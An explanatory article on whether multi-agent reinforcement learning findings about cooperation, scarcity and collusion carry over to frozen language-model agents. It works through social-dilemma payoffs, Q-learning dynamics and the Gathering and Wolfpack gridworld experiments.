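# Which multi-agent reinforcement learning findings apply to frozen language-model agents: effects of learning and effects of incentives

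## Two kinds of finding and two kinds of agent

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each one's reward depends partly on what the others do. Researchers use it, among other things, to find out when self-interested agents cooperate and when they fight over resources. Many of the experiments take place in gridworlds, which are simple simulated grids where agents move, gather and interact. More recently, researchers have put large language models into similar situations, usually by describing the game in text and asking the model for a move.

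Writers on AI risk often discuss the two bodies of work together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of many AI agents can go wrong, covers shared resources using GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of language models manage a fishery, a pasture or industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. The survey then links this result to *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), in which small neural networks learning to collect apples also learned to attack each other when apples were scarce.

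Those networks trained for 40 million steps, and their weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) changed throughout. A language model in a test of this kind may play only ten rounds, with fixed weights. Whether the older result applies to the newer agents depends on what caused the attacks. If scarcity itself made attacking rewarding, any agent that responds to payoffs should be similarly inclined to attack. If the attacks resulted from the way the networks learned, there is much less reason to expect them from an agent that doesn't learn that way.

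### Greed and fear as payoffs

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect, meaning to act for private gain at the others' expense. Four payoffs describe a dilemma with two players and two choices. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T.

Leibo and colleagues use a standard set of conditions. Mutual cooperation must pay better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other, which would earn each player the average of T and S (2R > T + S). Players must also have a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

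Greed is T minus R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is P minus S, the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses both words only for these payoff differences, not for emotions. Programs can face greed and fear in this sense whether or not they have emotions.

Three classic games, with payoffs from Leibo and colleagues, cover the possible combinations. The last two columns give an agent's best response, the action that earns it the most given what the other agent does.

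| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Best response to a cooperator | Best response to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Defect | Defect |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 | Defect | Cooperate |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it earns one unit more whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt, greed gives no reason to defect, because defecting against a cooperator earns one unit less than cooperating. The only reason to defect is the worry that the partner will. In Chicken, greed is the only reason to defect. Exploiting a cooperator earns more than cooperating, but two defectors get nothing, and a player who expects defection does better to cooperate.

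How much defection pays on average depends on the chance q that the partner cooperates:

advantage of defecting = q × greed + (1 − q) × fear

The expected gain from defecting is 1 at every q in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 − 2q in the Stag Hunt and 2q − 1 in Chicken. If the partner cooperates 80% of the time, defecting lowers the agent's average payoff by 0.6 in the Stag Hunt and raises it by 0.6 in Chicken, so the best response is to cooperate in the Stag Hunt and defect in Chicken. An agent that plays the same way in both games against this partner is not playing a best response in at least one of them.

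Only the order of the payoffs defines the game. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* defines a Prisoner's Dilemma by T > R > P > S and a Stag Hunt by R > T > P > S. An experimenter can therefore turn the Prisoner's Dilemma above into a Stag Hunt by cutting T from 4 to 2. Changing a single payoff this way is about the cleanest way to vary only the incentives.

Greed and fear also apply to larger groups. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a set of gridworld dilemmas for language models, compares the average returns of a defector and a cooperator as the number of cooperating co-players changes. Fear means that defectors earn more than cooperators when few others cooperate, and greed means that they earn more when many do. A plot of the two returns against the number of cooperators is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

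In a gridworld game, cooperation is a way of acting over hundreds of moves rather than a single choice. Leibo and colleagues called such games sequential social dilemmas. To find R, P, S and T for a game, they matched more and less aggressive agents against each other and used the average rewards as the four payoffs.

### An agent that learns by reinforcement

A reinforcement learner of the common type keeps a value estimate for each action in each situation it can tell apart: a running guess at how much reward will follow, now and later, from taking that action. After every move it corrects the guess:

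new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight future rewards get. For example, if the old estimate is 20, the reward is 3, the best estimate for the next action is 20, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, then the action's value based on the new experience is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21. The estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 20.1. Leibo and colleagues used a default discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its full value.

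A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one. So it explores by sometimes trying other actions to learn about them. Under the standard "epsilon-greedy" rule, the agent picks an action at random with a probability, epsilon, that is usually small, and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. In the gridworld experiments of Leibo and colleagues, epsilon began at 1, so every action was random, and fell steadily to 0.1.

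Learning this way takes a lot of experience, even in tiny games. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who remember only the last round. There are four possible last rounds and two actions, so each learner has only eight estimates to get right. When the learners updated after every move, they still needed around a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation. A gridworld has far too many situations for a table of estimates, so a neural network computes them instead, and training adjusts its weights.

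A second agent makes the problem harder. Most of the learners in these experiments are independent learners, meaning each learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are also learning, that environment keeps changing, which is called non-stationarity. An estimate that an agent formed while its partner was cooperating goes out of date once the partner discovers defection, and some of what the agent sees is only the partner's random exploration. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys the literature on ways to cope with this. But non-stationarity is part of what experiments on societies of learners are meant to capture, and Leibo and colleagues left it in on purpose.

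### An agent with frozen weights

A frozen language model keeps the same weights while it plays. It receives text and outputs an action. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests five commercial models in a ten-round game. Six players each decide how much to pay into a shared pool, and if the pool misses its target, they may all lose their savings. In each round, the model receives the rules, every player's past contributions and a request for its next contribution. The prompt does not show the running total, so a model that needs it has to add up the past contributions.

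The gridworld version is more elaborate. At each step the program that runs the experiment of Guo and colleagues sends the model:

- a text description of the 11-by-11 patch of squares around it
- the actions open to it, its recent steps and what it has seen other agents do
- evidence it has gathered about the hidden rules of that world
- summaries of earlier trials, and notes that the model wrote itself

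The model replies with one action and at most one edit to its notes. When a trial ends, it condenses the notes into a short list of lessons, which it gets back at the start of the next trial on the same map.

A frozen agent can still respond to its partner. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, is a fixed rule, yet it reacts to everything the partner does. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Each language model wrote a strategy and then turned it into code before play began, so the model took no part in the game. The code still took the history of the game as input and could answer defection with defection.

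The amounts of experience differ enormously:

| Experiment | Experience in the game | What changes during play |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, gridworld learners | 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 | The network's weights |
| Barfuss and Meylahn, Prisoner's Dilemma learners | About a million rounds when updating after every move | Eight value estimates per learner |
| Guo and colleagues, language models in gridworlds | At most 2,000 steps, in five trials of 400 | The record and notes in the prompt |
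| Willis and colleagues, strategies written in advance | 20 rounds | The history that the code takes as input |
| Huynh and colleagues, language models sharing a risk | 10 rounds | The history in the prompt |

Even the longest language-model test gives an agent one twenty-thousandth of the experience that the gridworld learners had. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because they have already been trained. A new gridworld network has to learn that apples are worth collecting, whereas a language model can follow written rules from the first move. It also has habits from its earlier training, many of them cooperative, so its opening move depends more on that training than on anything that has happened in the game.

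Frozen language models have no close equivalents of the settings that govern a learner. Their learning rate is in effect zero. They have no built-in discount factor of the kind in the formula, although the prompt may state how many rounds remain. The closest thing to exploration is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. But a random move doesn't correct any value estimate, and it can affect later play only by appearing in the history. When Huynh and colleagues set the temperature to zero, the contributions of four of their five models hardly changed.

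Any language model can also be trained further, and then it is no longer frozen. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with initially cooperative tendencies became opportunistic after reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, much as small networks had in earlier work. Whether findings carry over depends on whether the agent's weights change through play, which is separate from the type of network it uses.

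### Sorting the findings

The findings fall into two kinds, depending on what the experimenter varied. An incentive-structure finding is a result that changes when the payoffs, resources or number of players change but the agents stay the same. A learning-dynamics finding is a result that changes when the learning rule or its settings change but the game stays the same.

In their 2017 gridworld paper, Leibo and colleagues varied both the incentives and the learners. They changed the supply of apples and how long an attacked agent stayed out of the game, and in a hunting game they changed the bonus for hunting together. Separately, they changed the learners' discount factor, amount of stored experience and network size. Barfuss and Meylahn mostly studied the effects of learning. With the same payoffs, the most cooperative strategy was about twice as common when they kept the randomness of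 learning as when they averaged it out.

Many results depend on both the learner and the game's incentives. A larger network made agents more aggressive in the apple game because the hard skill there is aiming at a rival, and more cooperative in the hunting game because the hard skill there is hunting together. Network size is a property of the learner, but the game determined the direction of its effect. Results still depend on the learner even when an experiment holds it fixed. The finding that scarcity increases aggression describes how scarcity affects these learners after tens of millions of training steps. It carries over to a language model only if the model also becomes more aggressive when aggression becomes advantageous, which has to be tested.

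Some methods depend so heavily on learning that it is hard to see what they would do to a frozen opponent. Opponent-shaping, for instance, works by influencing how other agents update their strategies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which cited the apple-gathering work to support its warning, also noted that nobody had yet really transferred opponent-shaping or learned incentive schemes to language-model agents.

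The natural hypothesis is that findings about incentive structure carry over to frozen language models and findings about learning dynamics do not. Payoffs, scarcity and group size are features of the game that any agent faces, whereas a learning rate doesn't apply to an agent whose weights are fixed. Either half of this hypothesis could be wrong.

Frozen models may not respond to incentives. In the shared-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. But a group that cares only about its average payoff does best by contributing nothing when the chance of disaster is below one half and meeting the target when it is above. If frozen models often behave like this, findings about incentives will fail to carry over to them even when the incentives are the same.

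Frozen models may also adapt within the prompt much as learners do through their weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines in-context reinforcement learning as the case where a model with fixed parameters uses its interaction history to work out the task and improve its later choices. The agent's policy is a function of the current observation and the context, so all adaptation must happen through the context. The history must contain evidence that changes later decisions in a direction relevant to the task; a prompt that merely affects the output does not qualify. A model that meets this standard can be misled by stale evidence when its partners change, so non-stationarity remains a problem even though the weights are fixed. Some findings about learning dynamics might therefore apply to frozen models, insofar as they depend on agents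 adjusting to one another rather than on how value estimates are calculated.

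## Mathematical models of how learners behave in a dilemma

Theorists write payoffs and learning as equations to separate their effects. A game's payoffs determine which outcomes are stable, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The learning rule determines whether the players reach a stable outcome, which one, and how long it takes.

### What the payoffs determine

In a single round of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4), defection dominates, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Leaving aside random play, the Stag Hunt has two equilibria, one where both players cooperate and one where both defect. Its payoffs don't determine which one the players reach.

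Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma gives it more than one equilibrium too. Suppose both players use grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for good. A player who defects first earns 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. With discount factor γ, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3. But mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, at any γ. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that the theoretical possibility of cooperation is a poor guide to whether people cooperate in experiments.

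If the partner plays the same mix of moves every round, Q-learning (the value-estimating method from the previous section) converges on the best response to that mix, which depends on the payoffs. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, point out that this guarantee disappears when the partner is learning too. Q-learning can also fail when the partner follows a fixed rule that reacts to the learner. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, gives an example in which a learner without memory fails to find the best policy against a simple randomised tit-for-tat, however much it explores and however fast it adjusts.

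### The update rule and the choice rule

The simplest Q-learner has no memory of past rounds and keeps one estimate, Q(a), for each action a. After each round, it applies the update rule from the previous section to the estimate of the action it took, using its highest estimate as the guess about the future. It leaves the other action's estimate unchanged, and much of what follows depends on this.

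The learner also needs a rule for choosing. With two actions, an epsilon-greedy learner takes the one with the lower estimate with probability ε/2, however low that estimate is. The Boltzmann rule takes the size of the gap into account:

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp[(Q(D) − Q(C)) / τ])

Here τ is a temperature, and a higher τ means more exploration. A learner that values defection (D) one unit above cooperation (C) cooperates about 3% of the time at τ = 0.3, 27% at τ = 1 and 48% at τ = 10. When the gap is large, a Boltzmann learner almost never tries the action it values less, so it almost never finds out whether its low estimate is still right.

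### A worked example

In a simple example, two memoryless learners always take the action with the higher estimated value and never explore. Both care only about the current round (γ = 0), so each update moves an estimate a fraction α of the way towards the latest reward. Both start by valuing C at 3 and D at 4, the correct values against a partner who cooperates.

Since 4 is more than 3, both defect, and both receive 1. If both have a learning rate of 0.1, their estimate of D after n rounds of mutual defection is

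Q(D) = 1 + 3 × 0.9ⁿ

This gives 3.70, 3.43, 3.19 and 2.97 over the first four rounds. Since 2.97 is below 3, both switch to cooperation in the fifth round. Mutual cooperation yields 3, exactly what they expected, so their estimates never change again and they cooperate forever, even though defection is the dominant strategy.

This pattern also holds when both learn faster, as long as they learn equally fast. With both learning rates at 0.3, D falls to 2.47 after two rounds, and both learners return to cooperation. Identical learners always make the same move, so neither can exploit the other.

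The result changes if one learner has a learning rate of 0.3 and the other has 0.1. The table gives their estimates after each round.

| Round | Faster learner's move | Slower learner's move | Faster learner: C, D | Slower learner: C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Defect | 3, 3.10 | 3, 3.70 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 3, 2.47 | 3, 3.43 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 2.10, 2.47 | 3, 3.49 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 2.10, 2.03 | 3, 3.24 |
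| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | 1.47, 2.03 | 3, 3.31 |

In round 3 the faster learner returns to cooperation while the slower one defects. The faster learner earns nothing, so its estimate of the value of cooperation drops from 3 to 2.1. The slower learner earns 4, which raises its estimate of the value of defection. If the calculation continues, the two never cooperate in the same round. After round 80 both value cooperation at less than 1, the payoff from mutual defection, and they defect from then on.

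The payoffs are the same in both cases, but a difference in learning rates turns permanent cooperation into permanent defection. The defection depends on a very small difference in values. In round 29 the slower learner tries cooperating, but the faster one defects because it values D at 1.4701 and C at 1.4700. If the values had been reversed, both would have cooperated from then on.

The example leaves out a lot, above all exploration. Suppose one of the two equal learners defects at random after they have settled on cooperation. It earns 4, which raises its estimate of D from 2.97 to 3.07, and its partner's estimate of C falls to 2.7. Both defect in the next round. So cooperation lasts only if neither learner ever tests its estimate of defection. The starting values also matter, since learners who began by valuing C at 1 or less would never have tried it. The learners have no memory and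 ignore the future, so they can't punish defection or be deterred by the prospect of punishment.

### Turning learning into equations of motion

With random choices included, every run is different. Theorists deal with this by averaging the randomness out. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, assume that agents play a batch of K rounds without changing their behaviour, average what they experienced, and only then update. As K goes to infinity, the averages become exact expected values. Learning then becomes a deterministic rule that turns the agents' current probabilities into their next ones. For a memoryless learner using the Boltzmann rule, it is

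new probability of a ∝ p(a) × exp[(α/τ) × (expected reward of a − τ × ln p(a))]

where p(a) is the old probability. The reward term pushes the learner towards the better-paying action, and the logarithm pushes it back towards an even mix.

This can be solved by hand for the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because defection always earns exactly one unit more. Let L be the logarithm of the probability of defecting divided by the probability of cooperating. Each update replaces L with (1 − α)L + α/τ, so L approaches 1/τ from any starting point. At τ = 1, the probability of cooperating settles at 27%. The learning rate α affects only how fast L converges, and the discount factor has no effect.

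Learners behave less regularly in games whose circumstances change with play. Barfuss and colleagues applied their method to a version of Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict like a penalty kick, in which the kicker and the goalkeeper sometimes swap roles. The payoffs stayed the same throughout, but behavior varied with the learning algorithm and the learning rate. With a low discount factor and a learning rate of 0.02, Q-learners settled on an even mix of the two actions after about 600 steps. At a rate of 0.8, their behavior cycled. Actor-critic learners, which store a separate estimate of how good each situation is, appeared to move chaotically at the lower rate.

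Learning can also reach a self-correcting equilibrium, a concept associated with Macy and Flache's 2002 work on learning dynamics in social dilemmas. The expected change in behaviour is then zero, but each agent still has some chance of both good and bad outcomes, so its behaviour can keep changing. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) extends the idea to larger groups and finds that the predicted level of cooperation closely matches the level observed in experiments with people.

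### Cooperation that depends on out-of-date estimates

The averaged equations are seriously limited because they assume that a learner updates its estimates of all its actions at once, while an ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, compared the two in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5. The averaged equations predicted that cooperation would settle at about 23% within a few hundred steps. In one run of the ordinary algorithm, with a discount factor of 0.8, the learners began by cooperating 90% and 70% of the time and seemed to settle on mutual cooperation for about two million steps. Cooperation then collapsed, and the learners oscillated endlessly.

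The long cooperative phase comes from the same staleness as in the worked example. While both learners cooperate, the estimate of C rises and the estimate of D stays low because they hardly ever defect. If the gap reaches 10 at τ = 1, a learner tries defecting about once in 22,000 rounds. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Goll and colleagues used, each try closes only 1% of the distance to defection's true value. The learners eventually find that defection earns a higher reward, but only after a very large number of rounds, so a run stopped after a million steps would have looked like stable cooperation.

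Goll and colleagues then built a corrected set of equations in which each estimate changes in proportion to how often the learner takes that action. These equations reproduce both the long cooperative phase and the oscillation. At τ = 1, learners with a discount factor below about 0.75 eventually settle at 23% cooperation. Above that, even a slight difference between two learners' behaviour leads to repeated cycles. When one becomes more cooperative, the other, which is mostly defecting, quickly learns that defection now brings even higher rewards. It stops cooperating almost entirely, its partner's rewards fall, and later the roles reverse. Learners who started with high estimates of both actions had no long cooperative phase.

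Banchio and Mantegazza show how stale estimates can produce collusion, meaning that competitors keep prices high or divide a market between them instead of competing. Their explanation for epsilon-greedy learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma runs as follows:

1. While both cooperate, each learns that cooperating pays well. Occasional experiments also show that defecting against a cooperator pays even better.
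2. One learner starts to defect regularly, and the other soon follows.
3. Both now receive the low payoff from mutual defection, and their estimates of defection fall.
4. Neither has cooperated much since, so both still value cooperation at what it paid when the partner cooperated too.
5. Cooperation looks better again, and both go back to it at about the same time.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It requires a learner to be slow to correct its estimates of actions it rarely uses, but it doesn't require agreement, the threat of punishment or memory of what the other learner did. If the learner updates all its estimates at the same speed, the cycles disappear and it learns not to play dominated actions. Telling the learner what its other actions would have earned also helps it avoid dominated actions. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that spontaneous coupling can sustain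 high prices in a model of price competition, which offers one explanation for similar results in simulated pricing experiments with Q-learners. They also show that it can lead bidders in online advertising auctions to split the keywords between them.

Learners can get stuck in mutual defection for a similar reason, which Compte calls a Q-trap. A learner that tries cooperating while its partner defects gets the worst payoff, so escaping the trap usually requires both to try it at once. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, this happens with probability (ε/2)² per round, or once in 400 rounds at ε = 0.1 and once in 40,000 at ε = 0.01. More exploration and faster learning can help a learner escape, but they can also lower its average payoff and return it to the trap sooner. Random variation that affects each player's payoffs separately makes escape harder because it makes the two learners less synchronized.

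Compte also lets the people who deploy the learners add a fixed bias towards one action. In equilibrium they often choose a bias towards cooperation, because it makes the traps rarer and shorter. But a very strong bias leaves a learner open to exploitation, because a standard Q-learner matched with an agent that always cooperates will eventually learn that defecting earns a higher payoff.

### Learners that remember the last round

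Cooperation between memoryless learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma isn't an equilibrium, so making their estimates more accurate tends to end it. Learners that can see what happened in the last round can punish defection, which can make cooperation an equilibrium.

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners in self-play can move from mutual defection to the Pavlov strategy, which repeats a move that worked and switches after one that didn't. Two Pavlov players cooperate with each other. The proof requires an exploration rate ε small enough that random moves are rare, along with some further assumptions. Exploration therefore acts as a disturbance to the learners, and in simulations with ε = 0.01 they behave almost as if they never explored.

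*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes this setting with four payoffs, a discount factor, an exploration rate and a learning rate. The learners' current strategies alone don't determine what happens next, because two learners with the same strategy can have different value estimates, and one may be much closer to switching strategy.

Schaefer ran simulations to find where cooperation begins across this range of settings. He first worked out, from the payoffs and discount factor, how strongly a population choosing between grim trigger and constant defection would be drawn towards each. He then found that cooperative strategies start to appear when

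pull of cooperation ÷ pull of defection ≈ [γ / (1 − γ)] × K(α) × ε

where K(α) is a correction that depends on the learning rate and that he estimated from the simulations. Payoffs determine the left-hand side along with γ, and the learner's settings determine the rest of the right-hand side. At a given learning rate and discount factor, doubling exploration doubles how favourable the game must be. Schaefer tested learning rates and exploration rates only between 0.01 and 0.1, and he has no theoretical derivation of the formula.

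He then compared the Q-learners with people playing the repeated game in the laboratory. Under similar conditions, the two groups' cooperation rates had correlations above 0.8. He predicted human cooperation from the payoffs and discount factor alone, dropping the exploration and learning-rate terms. The comparison suggests that games which favour cooperation among Q-learners also favour it among players who learn very differently. This supports the idea that incentive findings carry over to frozen agents, although the people in these experiments were not frozen either.

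*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) models a different kind of learner. Each player knows the payoffs and has a belief about how the others behave. It plays close to its best response to that belief for a long stretch, then sometimes tests the belief against what it saw. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player may still explore by drawing a new one, with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the value the player expects and f is an increasing function. Players that expect a higher value therefore explore less. For example, if ξ is 0.01, a player whose belief passes explores 1% of the time when f(V) = 1 and 0.1% of the time when f(V) = 1.5.

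Badly off players explore most, so they are the most likely to disrupt the current combination of actions. As exploration and testing errors shrink towards zero, the players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the worst-off player's payoff. If a designer gives one player a function that makes it explore more, the process tends to favour equilibria that give that player a higher payoff. The exploration rule can therefore determine which equilibrium the players reach, even though the game's payoffs stay the same.

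Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe the market accurately enough, and the learning settings are suitable, every firm earns more in every long-run outcome than it would under ordinary competition. When the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. The result describes the very long run and does not show how soon collusion would appear.

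### Why exploration and fast learning can help or hurt

Other models give results that seem to contradict each other. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study actor-critic learners whose preferences follow

rate of change of preference = value difference − η × preference

where the preference is the logarithm of how much likelier one action is than another, and η is the strength of exploration. The last term gradually erases old preferences. Without it, the learners can't settle on a stable mix of actions. With enough of it, small disturbances die out, which also removes the chaos in Matching Pennies.

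They also tested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation helps keep the environment prosperous. At an intermediate level of exploration, learners could no longer get stuck in mutual defection, and cooperation could become the outcome from every starting point. For this to happen, the agents must care enough about the future and the environment must respond to what they do. The equations also assume that value estimates adjust much faster than behaviour.

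*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 40,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours for rewards that depend partly on reputation. In this model, cooperation is most vulnerable at intermediate levels of exploration. Cooperation rises if agents with worse reputations than their neighbours explore more, since they can repair their reputations by trying cooperation, while those with good reputations explore less and so avoid damaging theirs.

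Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergence of cooperation* that, in a similar grid of 10,000 agents, cooperation emerged only with a low learning rate and a high discount factor. Raising the learning rate turned a highly cooperative population into one of complete defection. They suggest that fast learners overwrite their past experience and settle too early on whatever is rewarded in the short run. Cooperation also depended on the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Populations cooperated fully when this gain was 0.42 or less and defected at higher values, although at 0.47 the same settings led to either 80% cooperation or none, depending on the random start.

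Both grid models train agents on rewards that differ from the payoffs of the original Prisoner's Dilemma, so some of the cooperation may come from changed incentives. Li and colleagues add reputation directly to an agent's reward. Zhao and colleagues make an agent with reputable neighbours partly value those neighbours' average payoff.

| Model | Learner and game | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
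| Banchio and Mantegazza | No memory, Prisoner's Dilemma | Updating all estimates at the same speed ends it |
| Goll and colleagues | No memory, Prisoner's Dilemma | Rarely trying defection prolongs it |
| Compte | No memory, Prisoner's Dilemma | More exploration and faster learning can end traps but also bring them back sooner |
| Schaefer | Memory of one round, Prisoner's Dilemma | More exploration means payoffs must favour it more |
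| Geng and colleagues | Environment responds to behaviour | Intermediate exploration helps most |
| Li and colleagues | Grid of neighbours with reputations | Intermediate exploration hurts most |
| Zhao and colleagues | Grid of neighbours with reputations | Faster learning destroys it |

Findings on exploration differ largely because cooperation is a stable outcome for some learners and not for others. It isn't stable for memoryless learners in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, who cooperate only while they underestimate what defection would earn. Exploration tends to correct that estimate and so end the cooperation. When memory or the environment gives agents a lasting reason to cooperate, exploration can help them find a cooperative outcome they would otherwise miss. It can also break up existing cooperation if partners respond to random defections by defecting too.

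Learning speed has several meanings in these models as well. In the worked example, the difference in learning speed between two agents mattered. Banchio and Mantegazza focus on the difference between two actions of the same agent, and Geng and colleagues on the difference between how fast an agent revises its estimates and how fast it changes its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues changed the learning rate for all agents at once. There is no reason to expect all of these differences and changes in speed to affect cooperation in the same direction.

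Exploration can also raise the cooperation rate without making learners prefer to cooperate. In the averaged Prisoner's Dilemma above, raising the temperature moves cooperation from almost zero towards 50%, because a learner that acts at random cooperates half the time. A higher cooperation rate is therefore not enough to show that agents have learned to cooperate through exploration.

### Assumptions that frozen language models break

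Most of these results hold only after far more updates than the ten or twenty rounds a language model may play. Wang and Wu's result about where players spend almost all their time does not help predict play over so short a period.

The equations also need small steps, because averaging works when an agent's behaviour barely changes while it gathers experience. But a language model can read that its partner defected and go from always cooperating to always defecting in the next round. Since one line of history can shift its behaviour by any amount, its behaviour doesn't follow a smooth path that an equation of motion could describe.

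Finally, most of the learners start with no knowledge of the game, which Barfuss and colleagues state as an assumption. A language model usually gets the payoffs in its prompt, so it can work out what defection would earn without trying it. If it does, it has no stale estimate of an untried action, and spontaneous coupling cannot arise. It can still have an outdated belief about its partner, for example if it expects defection from a partner that has since changed its strategy.

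Wang and Wu's players are the closest match in this respect, because they know the payoffs and are uncertain only about each other. But they keep their behaviour fixed for long stretches to make their tests reliable, and when a belief fails a test, they replace it at random. A language model isn't built to do either, and in a short game its habits from training could affect the result more than any equilibrium the players would eventually reach.

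## Gridworld experiments with reinforcement learners

A player in a matrix game defects by choosing a move, but an agent in a gridworld has to learn how to defect, even when it would gain from doing so. It must learn to walk, turn, aim and time its moves while it is finding out whether defecting increases its reward. The equations in the previous section leave out this learning problem, which Leibo and colleagues built their 2017 experiments around. Their paper is the starting point for findings on both the effects of learning and the effects of incentives.

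### Scarcity and conflict in Gathering

Gathering is a two-player game on a map with apples. Collecting an apple earns a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of frames. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a fixed time. Firing itself brings no reward or penalty, so the only reason to attack is to collect apples without competition for a while.

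Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back, which sets how scarce they are, and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game. They trained pairs of agents under each combination and measured aggression by how often agents fired while both players were in the game. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and less so otherwise. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the rate of firing, it almost always raised it.

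To see why, suppose the map yields one apple every five steps and the two players share them equally, so each collects 0.1 apples a step. A player that spends ten steps hunting its rival forgoes 1 apple. If the rival is then out for 25 steps, the attacker also collects the rival's share of 2.5 apples, for a net gain of 1.5. If the rival is out for only five steps, that share is 0.5 apples, and the attacker ends up with a net loss of 0.5. If apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, the attacker gains nothing by removing its rival, however long the time-out.

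Nothing in this calculation depends on how the agent learned. That is the case for treating the scarcity result as a finding about incentives.

### Payoff tables from trained agents

As the first section mentioned, Leibo and colleagues estimated payoffs by matching trained agents against each other. For Gathering, they did it in four steps:

1. They took agents trained where apples were plentiful and time-outs short, and counted their behaviour as cooperation. They counted the behaviour of agents trained under scarcity and long time-outs as defection.
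2. They drew agents from both groups and matched them against each other for one episode at a given apple supply and time-out length.
3. The average reward of two cooperators gave R and that of two defectors gave P. Mixed pairs gave S and T.
4. They repeated the draws until the four averages settled, and did the same for every combination of apple supply and time-out length.

Most of the combinations that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take everything. Fear arose because two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

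These payoffs depend partly on the agents. R is what two peaceful agents of a particular size and training history earn together, so better harvesters would give a different R on the same map. The labels are also a simplification, because agents can be more or less aggressive and the experimenters have to choose a cutoff.

### Hunting together in Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is larger if both are there, on the premise that a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the size of the team reward relative to the lone one. Raising either led to more wolves per capture. Some pairs learned to meet first and then hunt together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited beside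 it for its partner.

The team bonus clearly changes the wolves' incentives, but the capture radius is a less clear case. A larger radius changes the payoffs by rewarding a wolf that is still some distance from the prey, but it also lets the wolves earn the team reward with less precise timing. Either effect could increase cooperation.

The payoff tables for Wolfpack included all three classic games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken.
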